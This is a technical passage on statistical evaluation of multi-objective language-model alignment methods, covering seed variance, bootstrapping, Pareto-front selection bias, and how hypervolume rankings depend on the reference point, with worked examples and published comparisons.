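Repeats are rare because they take so much compute. Each run by Brown and colleagues took about five hours on four A100 GPUs, or 20 GPU hours. Five seeds at eleven penalty strengths for both algorithms would take 2,200 GPU hours. A method that covers every preference vector with one model takes much less compute to repeat. By Lee and colleagues' figures, five seeds would take about 45 GPU hours for MAESTRO and 510 for MORLHF.

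MORLHF trains each policy separately, so its points scatter independently, whereas an unlucky seed tends to shift the whole front when a single model produces every point. Error bars on individual points do not show this difference, so it helps to plot each seed's front as a separate thin line.

### The bootstrap over prompts

The bootstrap estimates how much the results depend on which prompts are in the test set. Researchers start from a table with one row per prompt, containing every policy's score on every objective. They draw the same number of rows at random with replacement, so some prompts appear several times and others not at all. They then recompute each policy's average scores and determine which points are dominated. They repeat this process at least a thousand times.

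Each draw must keep whole rows together, which preserves both the comparison on shared prompts and the correlation between objectives. If responses that score high on helpfulness tend to score low on harmlessness, the uncertainty around a point is a tilted ellipse, and separate error bars would not show the tilt.

Researchers can report the share of bootstrap samples in which a given point stays undominated, or the share in which method A's set covers all of method B's. If A covers B in 60 per cent of samples, the evidence that A dominates B is weak, even if the original plot shows dominance.

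However, this applies only to the policies the researchers trained. A bootstrap over 10,000 prompts can give very narrow ellipses around the results of one lucky training run.

### Attainment surfaces over seeds

Researchers can use an empirical attainment surface to show how a method varies between training runs. A run attains a position in the plot if one of its points is at least as good on both objectives. For each position, researchers calculate the share of runs that attain it. The median attainment surface is the edge of the region that at least half the runs attain, and it is also a staircase.

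In this invented example, one method has been through three training runs with the same three preference vectors:

| Run | First vector | Second vector | Third vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 6) | (5, 5) | (6, 2) |
| 2 | (3, 6) | (4, 4) | (7, 2) |
| 3 | (2, 7) | (5, 4) | (6, 3) |

All three runs attain (4, 4). Runs 1 and 3 attain (5, 4), so that point lies on the median surface. Only run 1 attains (5, 5).

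The more obvious summaries, pooling and averaging the runs, make the method look too good here. Pooling the nine points and drawing one front gives (2, 7), (3, 6), (5, 5), (6, 3) and (7, 2), which combines the best of all three runs and is better than one should expect from training the method once. Averaging the runs at each preference vector gives about (2.3, 6.3), (4.7, 4.3) and (6.3, 2.3). Only run 1 attains the middle average, and no run attains either of the others. The averages are still good estimates of the expected score at each vector, but a staircase through them is not the front of a typical run.

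With five seeds, the median surface is the boundary of the region that at least three runs attain, and it is a rough estimate. Plotting it with the surfaces that at least one run and all five runs attain shows the full spread.

### How a front collects lucky points

Keeping only the undominated points favours those whose measurement errors happened to raise their scores. Suppose several policies have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest of five measured scores will be about 0.12 too high, and the highest of fifty about 0.22 too high. A method tested at fifty settings will therefore appear about 0.1 better on average than an equally good method tested at five, which is one reason unequal tuning makes a comparison unfair.

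With two objectives, noise can also create the appearance of a trade-off. If fifty policies are equally good and their errors on the two objectives are independent, the expected number of undominated points is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{50} \approx 4.5$$

Four or five points would be undominated, and they would run from the top left of the plot to the bottom right, as such points always do. A reader who saw only these would conclude that the method offers several different balances, even though every policy has the same true scores. A plot of all fifty points would show a round cloud.

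The bootstrap does not correct this. Each resample adds new noise to averages that are already noisy, so the resampled fronts tend to lie even further out than the measured one. Researchers should not average these fronts and present the result as a better estimate.

A better remedy is to choose the points on one set of prompts and plot their scores on another. The lucky part of each score then mostly disappears. Some of the chosen points will turn out to be dominated, but they should stay in the plot. Lee and colleagues tuned Panacea's settings on prompts that they kept out of the final evaluation. Testing on new prompts cannot show whether a policy is good only because its training run was lucky, so researchers have to train again with new seeds before claiming that the method produces such policies reliably.

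Choosing the best checkpoint has the same effect. He et al. take each method's highest win rate from a curve measured on 1,000 test examples during training. At a win rate of about 85 per cent, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so the best of several checkpoints could easily gain a point or more by luck. That is more than DAR's 0.3-point lead on harmlessness but far less than its 15-point lead on summarisation.

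### Certifying which models are on the front

Shan and colleagues fix a confidence level in advance and collect comparisons until they can identify the models on the front with that confidence. Their algorithm, Vector-Borda Empirical-Gap Elimination (VB-EGE), assumes that every model has a hidden score on each objective and that people's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model for each objective.

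They use a strict definition of dominance, in which a model is off the front only if another model is better on every objective. A model that ties with another on one objective is therefore not dominated by it. They argue that a user who cares only about that objective has no reason to reject either model. They also have a technical reason, which is that the algorithm stops only once it has distinguished the models, and no amount of data can separate an exact tie.

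The algorithm estimates each model's Borda score instead of its hidden score. A Borda score is the model's average probability of beating the other models on one objective. A model with a higher hidden score always has a higher Borda score, so the same models are on the front with either score. Borda scores are also easy to estimate by comparing a model with randomly chosen opponents and counting its wins.

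In each phase of VB-EGE, every undecided model faces more random opponents on every objective. The algorithm then calculates a gap for each model, which measures how clearly the model is dominated or on the front. For a model that appears dominated, the algorithm finds each rival's smallest lead over it on any objective, and the gap is the largest of these. Suppose a model has Borda scores of 0.40 and 0.45, and the rival that determines its gap has 0.55 and 0.50. The rival leads by 0.15 and 0.05, so the gap is 0.05. For a model that appears to be on the front, the gap depends on how far it beats each rival on the objective where it beats that rival by the most. An adjustment keeps the model in the comparisons while it may still be needed to prove that others are dominated.

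If the largest gap is wide enough, the algorithm settles that model's status, removes it from further testing and recalculates the gaps for the rest. When no remaining gap is wide enough, a new phase begins. With the standard settings, the number of comparisons per model and objective by the end of phase m, and the gap needed for a decision, are about

$$n_m \approx 2 \cdot 4^m \ln\frac{4Kdm^2}{\delta}, \qquad \text{gap} > 2^{1-m}$$

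where K is the number of models, d is the number of objectives and δ is the permitted chance of error. Each phase halves the gap that the algorithm can resolve and roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. Shan and colleagues prove that the whole front is correct with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with this guarantee can need fewer comparisons, apart from logarithmic factors.

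The guarantee requires many comparisons. With 35 models, five objectives and δ = 0.05, detecting a gap of one percentage point takes until about the eighth phase, when each undecided model has had about 1.8 million comparisons on each objective. An ordinary test of two models on one objective would have an even chance of detecting the same gap with about 19,000 comparisons per model. VB-EGE needs far more because its guarantee covers every model, objective and phase at once.

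Shan and colleagues tested the algorithm on three sets of human votes, with a 5 per cent permitted chance of error:

| Dataset | Models | Objectives | Recorded votes | Comparisons drawn | Models on the front |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-140K | 35 | 5 | 73,135 | 86.8 million | 3 |
| Search-Arena-24K | 8 | 9 | 4,305 | 124.3 million | 5 |
| VisionArena-Battle | 12 | 8 | 12,937 | 8.8 million | 3 |

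VB-EGE found the correct front in all 100 trials on each dataset. A version that kept testing models it had already settled needed 4 to 17 times as many comparisons. The search dataset has the fewest models but needed the most comparisons, because the required number grows with the inverse square of the gaps.

The algorithm sampled repeatedly from the recorded votes, drawing about 680 times as many comparisons as there were votes in the vision dataset and about 29,000 times as many in the search dataset. The "correct" front is the one that these votes imply, so the 95 per cent confidence applies to recovering the front of a fixed dataset. As Shan and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover the chance that another group of voters would have produced a different front.

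For the search models, that chance is considerable. The 4,305 votes cover 28 pairs of models on nine objectives, or about 17 votes per pair on each objective. Even if the votes were evenly spread, each Borda score would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Noise of this size makes dominance harder to find, since a lucky score on one of the nine objectives is enough to keep a model on the front. Some of the five search models on the front may be there for that reason. The test also left out ties and votes that both responses were bad. These made up 27.5 to 38 per cent of the votes on the models, depending on the dataset, counting a vote once for each objective it falls under.

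Researchers could use the same approach on a sweep by treating each operating point as a model. Few could pay for millions of human votes, but an automatic judge can make many more comparisons, and dropping points once their status is clear would save much of the cost. Even without the algorithm, a plot can use different symbols for points that are clearly on the front, clearly dominated or still undecided. With 500 prompts and a single training run, many points may well be undecided.

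## Computing hypervolume and setting the reference point

When two fronts cross, as those of methods A and B do, a plot alone cannot settle which method is better. Hypervolume gives each method a single number. With two objectives it is the area between the method's staircase and the reference point, and with three it is a volume. For objectives on which higher is better, Friedrich, Neumann and Thyssen (2018), in *Multiplicative Approximations, Optimal Hypervolume Distributions, and the Choice of the Reference Point*, define the hypervolume of a set Y from a reference point r as

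$$H_r(Y) = \mathrm{vol}\left(\bigcup_{y \in Y} [r_1, y_1] \times \dots \times [r_d, y_d]\right)$$

Each point y dominates a box with y at one corner and r at the opposite corner. The hypervolume is the volume of the union of these boxes, which counts each overlap once. Older papers use other names for it, including "size of the space covered" and "S-metric" (Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete, 2020, *The Hypervolume Indicator*). Many of those papers minimise their objectives instead of maximising them, so their reference points have high values.

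### The calculation for two objectives

A single pass through the sorted points gives the area:

1. Discard every point that is not better than the reference point on both objectives.
2. Sort the remaining points by their first score, highest first.
3. Set the current height to the reference point's second score.
4. Take the points in order. If a point's second score is above the current height, add a rectangle to the total and raise the current height to that score. The rectangle is as wide as the point's first score minus the reference point's, and as tall as the rise in height. If the second score is not above the current height, skip the point.

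For methods A and B and a reference point of (0, 0), the rectangles are:

| Method | Point | Width | Rise in height | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (6, 2) | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| A | (5, 5) | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| A | (2, 6) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| B | (8, 1) | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| B | (4, 4) | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| B | (1, 8) | 1 | 4 | 4 |

A's hypervolume is 29 and B's is 24.

Without the first step, code that multiplies the two negative margins of a point at (−1, −1) would give it an area of 1, even though the point is worse than the reference point on both objectives.

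For up to three objectives, the time needed to compute hypervolume exactly grows only slightly faster than the number of points, so a sweep of a few dozen policies takes almost no time. Exact calculation becomes slow with many objectives, and Friedrich and colleagues note that researchers then estimate the volume by drawing positions at random and measuring the share that the set dominates.

### Distant reference points favour extreme policies

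With the reference point at (−4, −4), the same six points give hypervolumes of 93 for A and 104 for B, which reverses the ranking.

To see why, suppose the reference point moves down by d on the first axis. The dominated region gains a strip of width d, whose height is the set's best second score minus the reference point's second coordinate. Starting from (0, 0), A gains 6d because its best second score is 6, and B gains 8d because its best is 8. Policies in the middle of the front don't affect the strip. Moving the reference point down on the second axis similarly adds a strip whose length is set by the best first score.

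With the reference point at (−t, −t), the totals are

$$H(A) = 29 + 12t + t^2, \qquad H(B) = 24 + 16t + t^2$$

The two hypervolumes are equal at t = 1.25. A's is larger for any closer reference point on this diagonal that is still worse than all six points, and B's is larger for any more distant one.

Guerreiro and colleagues define a point's contribution as the hypervolume that the set loses when that point is removed. The contributions in this example show where B's gain comes from:

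| Method | Point | Contribution from (0, 0) | Contribution from (−4, −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 6) | 2 | 6 |
| A | (5, 5) | 9 | 9 |
| A | (6, 2) | 2 | 6 |
| B | (1, 8) | 4 | 20 |
| B | (4, 4) | 9 | 9 |
| B | (8, 1) | 4 | 20 |

The neighbours of a middle point bound its contribution to the hypervolume, so moving the reference point does not change it. An end point has no neighbour on one side, so its contribution extends to the reference point. With the reference point at (−4, −4), B's two end points alone have a hypervolume of 95, which is more than A's whole set has, although neither end point is a balanced policy.

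The same reasoning gives a general formula for two objectives. Let Δ be one method's lead in hypervolume over another, and let Δ₁ and Δ₂ be its leads in the best first score and the best second score. If the reference point is already worse than every point in both sets, lowering it by a on the first axis and by b on the second changes the lead to

$$\Delta + a\,\Delta_2 + b\,\Delta_1$$

If one method has a larger hypervolume than another and its best score on each axis is also better, it keeps the larger hypervolume however far away the reference point moves. But if the other method's best score is better on either axis, some distant reference point gives that method the larger hypervolume.

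*Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives an example in which changing the reference point changes which of two sets has the larger hypervolume. Both objectives are costs, so lower is better. With the reference point at (11, 9), the first set has a hypervolume of 44 and the second 40. With it at (10, 11), the first has 48 and the second 49. Neither reference point looks unreasonable, and neither is further out than the other on both axes.

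Percentage leads are even less stable than rankings. A leads B by 21 per cent with the reference point at (0, 0) and by 32 per cent with it at (0.3, 0.3). With it at (−100, −100), B leads by only 3.5 per cent, because both totals consist mostly of empty space that the two methods share.

### When the compared methods set the reference point

Lee and colleagues set the reference point by taking the lowest score on each objective across all methods and preference vectors, then subtracting a tenth of the range. This places every measured policy inside the region counted toward the hypervolume, but it also makes the reference point depend on which methods are compared.

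The scores of A and B run from 1 to 8 on both axes. The rule puts the reference point at 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 on each, and A has the larger hypervolume, 25.49 to 19.29. Suppose a weak baseline with a single policy at (−3, −3) is added. All six existing points dominate it, so it has no bearing on the choice between A and B. But it moves the reference point to −3 − 1.1 = −4.1 on each axis, and B then has the larger hypervolume, 106.41 to 95.01. Even a much stronger baseline would reverse the order, as long as its policy scored below about −0.41 on both objectives.

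A badly trained baseline can cause this by accident, and a reader who sees only the hypervolumes cannot detect the effect. Hypervolumes calculated under such a rule are also of little use to later researchers, because adding a new method to the table may move the reference point, and then every old hypervolume has to be recalculated from the original scores.

*On Scalability of Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms on Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (Tang, Liang and Li, 2026) describes the usual rule in optimisation research, which is to place the reference point slightly beyond the nadir point. The nadir point combines the worst value on each objective among the points of the Pareto front, so dominated points don't affect it. If the true front is unknown, researchers use the undominated points from all the algorithms together. For A and B the nadir point is (1, 1). Adding the baseline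 at (−3, −3) doesn't change it, because that policy is dominated. With a margin of a tenth of the range, A still leads B by 25.49 to 19.29 and the baseline scores zero.

An extreme policy can still move the nadir point. Suppose the third method has one policy, trained only for the first objective, that scores (9, −3). No other policy dominates it because it has the best first score. The nadir point becomes (1, −3), the reference point becomes (0.2, −4.1), and B has a larger hypervolume than A, 54.38 to 51.58. Alignment papers often include policies trained for a single objective, so this is a more realistic problem than a baseline that is bad at everything.

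Tang and colleagues found a different problem with the usual rule. They compared algorithms on large combinatorial problems, such as planning a route through thousands of cities, and performance varied so much that all of the weaker algorithms' solutions fell outside the reference point. Sometimes only the best algorithm had a hypervolume above zero. Instead, they generated random solutions to each problem, kept the undominated ones, and placed the reference point a tenth of the range beyond the worst value on each objective.

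The one-tenth margin is the same as in Lee and colleagues' rule, but the random solutions do not come from any of the competing algorithms, so adding or removing an algorithm does not move the reference point. However, random solutions can be very poor, and a reference point far from the good solutions gives more weight to the ends of the front.

### What a higher hypervolume proves

If one set dominates another, its region contains the other's region and more, so it has the higher hypervolume for any reference point worse than every point in both sets. Guerreiro and colleagues call this property strict monotonicity and write that only measures based on hypervolume have it.

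A set can have a higher hypervolume than another without dominating it. From the reference point (0, 0), A scores 29 and B scores 24, but neither set dominates the other. A higher score for A from any one reference point shows only that B does not dominate A. If the ranking reverses between two reference points, neither set dominates.

No point in A is as good as B's (1, 8) on both objectives. With the reference point at (0, 7), only that policy contributes to the hypervolume, so B scores 1 and A scores 0. Placing the reference point just below any other point in B that A does not cover likewise gives B the higher hypervolume. A's set therefore covers B's exactly when no reference point gives B the higher hypervolume. Researchers who want to claim dominance would do better to check coverage directly, which takes a few comparisons between objective vectors.

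The method in *APEX* (2026) trains an image generator on four objectives and changes their weights during training, while the main baseline keeps the weights fixed and equal. The paper reports a hypervolume 10.9 times the baseline's and says the figure "quantifies this Pareto dominance". But the baseline renders text in images more accurately (0.88 against 0.83), so the new method does not dominate it, despite the larger hypervolume.

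### Rescaling an axis and adding points

Multiplying one objective's scores by 10 multiplies every method's hypervolume by 10, provided the reference point is scaled the same way. Adding a constant to the scores and to the reference point leaves the hypervolumes unchanged. Linear rescaling therefore preserves the order of the methods and the ratios between their hypervolumes.

Linear rescaling can still cause trouble in one common form, which maps the lowest observed score on each objective to 0 and the highest to 1, then measures hypervolume from (0, 0). For A and B, this puts the reference point at (1, 1) in the original units, where A's hypervolume is 18 and B's is 9. B's two end points contribute nothing because each is level with the reference point on one objective. This is why the advice is to set the reference point slightly below the worst observed score on each objective.

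Non-linear rescaling can change which method ranks higher even when the reference point is rescaled with the scores. In the example, A leads B by 29 to 24 with the reference point at (0, 0), but taking the square root of every score puts B ahead by 5.66 to 5.60. Square roots compress high scores more than low ones, which here helps B, whose front is weaker in the middle.

Alignment researchers make a choice of this kind when they decide which model output to plot on an axis. Lee and colleagues plot their humour classifier's logit, a score with no upper limit that a logistic curve converts into the probability that a reply is humorous. Logits of 2 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.88 and 0.98, so the same gap is 2 on a logit axis and 0.10 on a probability axis. Either axis would be defensible, but the choice could change the hypervolume rankings.

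Because extra points never lower a hypervolume, the method with more measured policies has an advantage even when the measurements have no noise. Suppose a method's true front is a straight line from (0, 10) to (10, 0), and researchers measure it at evenly spaced points, including both ends:

| Points measured | Hypervolume from (0, 0) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25 |
| 11 | 45 |
| 21 | 47.5 |
| 51 | 49 |

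The true front encloses an area of 50. Someone who compared one method at 11 points with an equally good method at 3 would report an 80 per cent improvement solely because of the difference in the number of points. Measurements that are favourable by chance widen the gap. Comparisons between papers have the same problem. For three objectives, Lee and colleagues used 13 preference vectors, whereas Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used 36 in *PARM*.

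### Reference points in published comparisons

For its main results, *APEX* uses the untrained image generator as the reference point. Each trained model contributes one point, so its hypervolume is the product of its four improvements, after division by fixed constants. This choice makes the hypervolume easy to interpret as progress over the untrained generator. It also makes the result very sensitive to small improvements, because the product is close to zero whenever any factor is.

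The paper lists all the scores, so readers can recalculate the hypervolumes from a different reference point. The last column below uses a score of zero on every objective as the reference point, with the paper's scaling constants.

| Model | Text accuracy | Human preference | Image quality | Aesthetics | From the untrained model (× 10⁻⁵) | From zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained for text only | 0.92 | 22.44 | 4.06 | 5.32 | 0.00 | 0.343 |
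| Trained for preference only | 0.69 | 23.53 | 4.22 | 5.92 | 1.11 | 0.312 |
| Fixed weights | 0.88 | 22.62 | 4.24 | 5.51 | 0.41 | 0.358 |
| APEX | 0.83 | 23.03 | 4.42 | 5.92 | 4.49 | 0.385 |

With the reference point at zero, APEX still ranks first, but its advantage over fixed weights shrinks from 10.9 times to 1.08 times, and the preference-only model drops from second place to last. The 10.9 figure therefore depends mostly on the choice of reference point, although zero is a poor choice here because no working image generator would score anywhere near it on these scales.

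The text-only model has a hypervolume of zero in the paper because it scores below the untrained model on two objectives. The shortfall on image quality is 0.01, on a scale that the paper divides by 5. The results come from single training runs, so a difference that small could easily be noise. A slightly lower reference point would have given this model a positive hypervolume.

In another comparison in the paper, APEX's advantage is 3.2 times, with hypervolumes of about 0.0010 and 0.0003. This comparison uses ten checkpoints from each training run, with early-training performance as the reference point. Both the reference point and the number of points differ from the main results, so the drop from 10.9 to 3.2 cannot be attributed to either difference alone.

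When two objectives in language-model alignment conflict, a policy trained mainly for one usually becomes worse than the starting model on the other. If the starting model were the reference point, the policies at both ends of a typical harmless–helpful sweep would therefore add nothing to the hypervolume, even though some users want them.

Lee and colleagues' rule avoids that problem, and their other published figures give some idea of how much their rankings depend on the rule. They report each method's lowest weighted score across preference vectors and the gap between that score and its highest, so adding the two gives the highest score. On BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, the highest score averages 2.41 for Bone Soups and 1.92 for MAESTRO over five seeds.

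A weighted average cannot exceed the larger of the two scores in it, so Bone Soups reaches at least 2.41 on one objective. When MAESTRO receives a request for that objective alone, it reaches at most 1.92. Unless one of MAESTRO's other policies happens to go further, Bone Soups has the better best score by about 0.49. By the formula for two objectives, each point by which the reference point moves down on the other axis then reduces MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume by about 0.49. Dividing the lead by this number gives the move that would eliminate it:

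| Dataset and objectives | MAESTRO's lead in hypervolume | Bone Soups' lead in best weighted score | Move that would eliminate MAESTRO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails, harmlessness and helpfulness | 1.115 | 0.49 | 2.3 |
| BeaverTails, humour and helpfulness | 1.891 | 0.29 | 6.5 |
| Reddit TL;DR, summary quality and faithfulness | 0.008 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

These estimates come from averages, but the contrast between them is large. MAESTRO's hypervolume in the first row is 10.59, the area of a square with sides of about 3.3, so moving the reference point by 2.3 would be drastic. For humour and helpfulness, a reasonable reference point is unlikely to reverse the order. On the summarisation task, an extra baseline scoring only about 0.04 below the current minimum on one objective could put Bone Soups ahead.

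The rule also leaves unclear whether the minimum over methods and preference vectors is taken once across all five seeds or separately for each seed. If it is taken separately, the five hypervolumes behind each average are measured from different reference points, and part of their standard deviation comes from that difference.

Lin and colleagues use hypervolume to evaluate PARM, a small reward model that steers a larger frozen language model while it generates text. The main rival, GenARM, does this with a separate reward model for each objective. These are the hypervolumes for the two methods:

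| Task | Objectives | PARM | GenARM | PARM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, steering a 7-billion-parameter model | 2 | 113.38 | 99.34 | 14.1% |
| Safety, steering a 65-billion-parameter model | 2 | 121.73 | 114.76 | 6.1% |
| General assistance | 3 | 82.12 | 44.38 | 85.0% |

The percentages in the last column are not evidence that PARM helps a small model more than a large one, or that it helps most with three objectives. They depend on the reference point. Suppose PARM and GenARM had the same best score on each axis in the first row. Moving the reference point further away would then leave PARM's lead at 14.04 units of area, but if the move doubled GenARM's area, the lead would fall to 7.1 per cent. Comparing the first two rows requires the same reference point in both. The third row is a volume, and comparing its percentage with those for areas makes little sense even if the reference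 points share coordinates.

### Fixing and reporting the reference point

A reference point should not depend on the results it will be used to compare. One option is the lowest average score on each objective that anyone would accept in a deployed model, so that policies below that level add no hypervolume. Another is the starting model's average score minus a fixed margin, such as two standard deviations of its scores across responses. At the correlation of about −0.65 that Lee and colleagues measured between harmlessness and helpfulness, a policy that gained about three standard deviations on one objective would lose about two on the other, which this margin would cover.

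The rest of the procedure is short:

1. Write down the reference point before training or evaluating the methods, and give its coordinates in the paper.
2. Use the same coordinates for every method, every seed and every bootstrap sample.
3. Measure every method at the same number of preference vectors.
4. Report how many of each method's points fall outside the reference point.
5. Recalculate the hypervolumes from at least one closer and one more distant reference point.
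6. If the order changes, report where it changes.
7. Publish the objective vectors.

The fifth and sixth steps need no further training or scoring. Researchers who had chosen (0, 0) as the reference point in advance could report that A has a hypervolume of 29 and B has 24. They could add that A also leads from (0.3, 0.3), by 25.49 to 19.29, and that B leads once the reference point falls below (−1.25, −1.25).

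Publishing the score vectors is the most useful step, because it lets readers correct any mistake in the other steps. A sweep of eleven preference vectors on two objectives produces 22 numbers per method, or 110 with five seeds, which fit in an appendix. Anyone can then apply a different reference point, add a new method without rerunning the old ones, or check whether one set covers another. The recalculation for APEX was possible only because the paper printed four scores for each model beside the hypervolume.

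## Checking hypervolume against other summary numbers

Hypervolume depends on where a method's points lie, but not on which users get which policy. Suppose method B gave its (8, 1) policy to users who asked for the second objective and its (1, 8) policy to users who asked for the first. Its hypervolume from (0, 0) would still be 24, although both groups would get the opposite of what they wanted, so many papers report other numbers alongside hypervolume.

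### Scores for the requested preferences

Let y(w) be the objective vector that a method achieves when a user requests the preference vector w, and let s(w) = w · y(w) be its weighted score. Lee and colleagues summarise these scores over the set W of requested preference vectors in three ways:

$$\text{mean inner product} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} s(w)$$

$$\text{minimum scalarised return} = \min_{w \in W} s(w)$$

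$$\text{preference gap} = \max_{w \in W} s(w) - \min_{w \in W} s(w)$$

The mean inner product measures how well a method serves requests on average. The minimum scalarised return is the method's score on the request it serves worst, and the preference gap is the difference between its scores on the best-served and worst-served requests. To calculate any of these measures, researchers need to know which preference vector produced each point.

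Here are the weighted scores for methods A and B, with their three points matched in order to three preference vectors:

| Method | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | Mean | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5.67 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6.67 | 4 | 4 |

B has the higher mean inner product, although A has the larger hypervolume measured from (0, 0). A is also better on the minimum and the gap. If B's two end policies went to the wrong users, B's mean would fall from 6.67 to 2.

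The mean also depends on how many requests of each kind it includes. B leads here because two of the three requests are for a single objective. If more than two thirds of users wanted an even balance, A would have the higher mean.

A policy can have a small preference gap because it serves all users equally badly. For example, a policy that ignores the request and always scores (1, 1) has a gap of zero, but policy A serves every user better. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this problem and interpret the gap together with the minimum and the plotted front.

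Noise affects the minimum and the gap more than it affects the mean. Suppose eleven weighted scores are truly equal, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the lowest measured score will be about 0.16 too low, and the gap will be about 0.32 instead of zero.

### Rescaling and shifting a reward

Linear rescaling leaves the hypervolume ranking unchanged if the reference point is rescaled with the scores, but it can reverse a ranking based on mean inner product. Suppose method C achieves (1, 5), (4, 3) and (9, 1) for the same three requests. Its mean is 5.83, slightly above A's 5.67. If researchers halve every score on the first objective without changing the responses, C's mean falls to 4.00 and A's to 4.25, so A leads.

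Adding a constant to one reward changes every method's mean by the same amount, so it does not affect that ranking, but it can change which method has the higher minimum. If researchers subtract 6 from every score on the first objective, the weighted scores become 6, 2 and 0 for A, and 8, 1 and 2 for B. B now has the higher minimum, 1 to 0.

This is a practical problem because a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry rule has no natural zero. Researchers can set the zero and the scale by subtracting the starting model's average score on each objective and dividing by its standard deviation across responses. A minimum below zero then means that, for at least one request, the method's weighted score is lower than the starting model's.

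Tan and colleagues use a related measure, preference compliance, which is the average cosine similarity between the requested preference vector and the resulting scores:

$$\text{compliance} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{w_i \cdot y_i}{\|w_i\|\,\|y_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so when a user weights two objectives equally, scores of (0.1, 0.1) and (5, 5) both get a perfect 1. Using it also means assuming that this user wants equal scores on both objectives, which makes little sense when each reward has an arbitrary zero. With equal weights, PLC's reward-model scores of 1.93 and 0.18 have a cosine similarity of 0.77, but this does not show that PLC ignored the weights.

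Tan and colleagues write that PLC's compliance stays above 0.9 on BeaverTails. That threshold is low, because a policy that ignored the requested preferences and always had equal positive scores would reach 0.90 on their six preference vectors. They also note that researchers have no standard way to test how well responses match a requested preference vector.

### Four measures and four winners

Lee and colleagues report hypervolume and the three weighted-score measures for five methods, averaged over five training seeds. On the two BeaverTails tasks, MAESTRO is best on all four measures.

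| Objectives | Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, helpfulness | Rewarded Soups | 8.790 | 0.976 | 0.293 | 2.032 |
| | Bone Soups | 9.475 | 1.124 | 0.407 | 2.003 |
| | RiC | 6.603 | 0.828 | 0.024 | 2.162 |
| | Panacea | 7.717 | 0.766 | 0.315 | 1.245 |
| | MAESTRO | 10.590 | 1.320 | 0.760 | 1.161 |
| Humour, helpfulness | Rewarded Soups | 5.540 | 0.995 | 0.349 | 2.001 |
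| | Bone Soups | 6.976 | 1.232 | 0.665 | 1.820 |
| | RiC | 4.547 | 0.901 | −0.049 | 2.313 |
| | Panacea | 4.464 | 0.766 | 0.196 | 1.347 |
| | MAESTRO | 8.867 | 1.505 | 1.084 | 1.110 |

MAESTRO's high minimums fit its design, since it trains on the preferences that its current policy serves worst. Lee and colleagues explain why training for the average can leave a few users poorly served. Suppose a change to a policy raises the weighted score by 1 for 90 per cent of preferences and lowers it by 1 for the other 10 per cent, which already had lower scores. The average rises by 0.8, while the minimum falls by 1.

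On the summarisation task, each measure puts a different method first:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product | Minimum | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.923 | 0.329 | −0.274 | 1.958 |
| Bone Soups | 1.470 | 0.645 | **−0.184** | 2.256 |
| RiC | 1.321 | 0.331 | −0.244 | **1.324** |
| Panacea | 0.790 | **0.670** | −0.618 | 3.139 |
| MAESTRO | **1.478** | 0.604 | −0.282 | 2.153 |

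RiC's first place means little. Its highest weighted score (the minimum plus the gap) is 1.08, compared with 2.07 for Bone Soups. Bone Soups scores higher on both its worst-served and its best-served request, and its gap is larger only because its best score is so much higher.

Panacea has the highest mean inner product but the lowest hypervolume. A lopsided front produces this combination, because the mean inner product adds scores while hypervolume multiplies them. For example, a policy that always scores (13, 1) has weighted scores of 1, 7 and 13 for the three requests in the running example. Its mean is 7, higher than A's or B's, but its hypervolume from (0, 0) is only 13. It also has the lowest minimum and the largest gap of the three policies, as Panacea does among the methods in the table.

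Panacea's highest weighted score is 2.52, so it must score at least 2.52 on one objective. Its lowest is −0.62, so for some request at least one of its scores is −0.62 or lower. These figures suggest that its front reaches far along one axis but stays low on the other, although they do not show which objective is stronger.

These numbers do show that Panacea responds to the requested preference. If a policy ignores the request, its weighted scores over an evenly spaced grid of two-objective preference vectors lie on a straight line, so their mean is halfway between the lowest and highest scores. For Panacea, the halfway point is 0.95, well above the mean of 0.67. However, a mean close to the halfway point doesn't show that a policy ignores the request. For MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, the halfway point is 1.34 and the mean is 1.32, yet its answers to the hunting question clearly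 change with the weights.

Panacea's last place on hypervolume is also more certain than its first place on mean inner product. It leads Bone Soups by only 0.025 on the mean, and the standard deviations across seeds are 0.015 and 0.024. Its hypervolume is 0.133 below that of the next-lowest method, with standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.024. Lee and colleagues wrote their own version of Panacea because they had no code for it that they could run in their setting, so the original might have a different front.

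### When the measures agree

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, report both hypervolume and mean inner product for CAGE, which steers a frozen model while it generates text. On a safety task with a 7-billion-parameter model, the two measures rank the methods identically:

| Method | Hypervolume | Mean inner product |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE | 261.26 | 0.795 |
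| MOD | 114.05 | 0.513 |
| GenARM | 110.66 | 0.506 |
| PARM | 102.64 | 0.502 |

CAGE's hypervolume is 2.29 times that of the best baseline, and its mean inner product is 1.55 times that of the best baseline. These are improvements of 129 and 55 per cent, but Chen and colleagues describe them as more than 200 and more than 150 per cent.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both numbers come from the same responses and reward models. A poorly run baseline would score badly on both. GenARM is ahead of PARM here, but Lin and colleagues, who developed PARM, reported the opposite order on a similar safety task. Different settings or reference points could explain the reversal, but a second summary of the same run cannot show which ranking is right.

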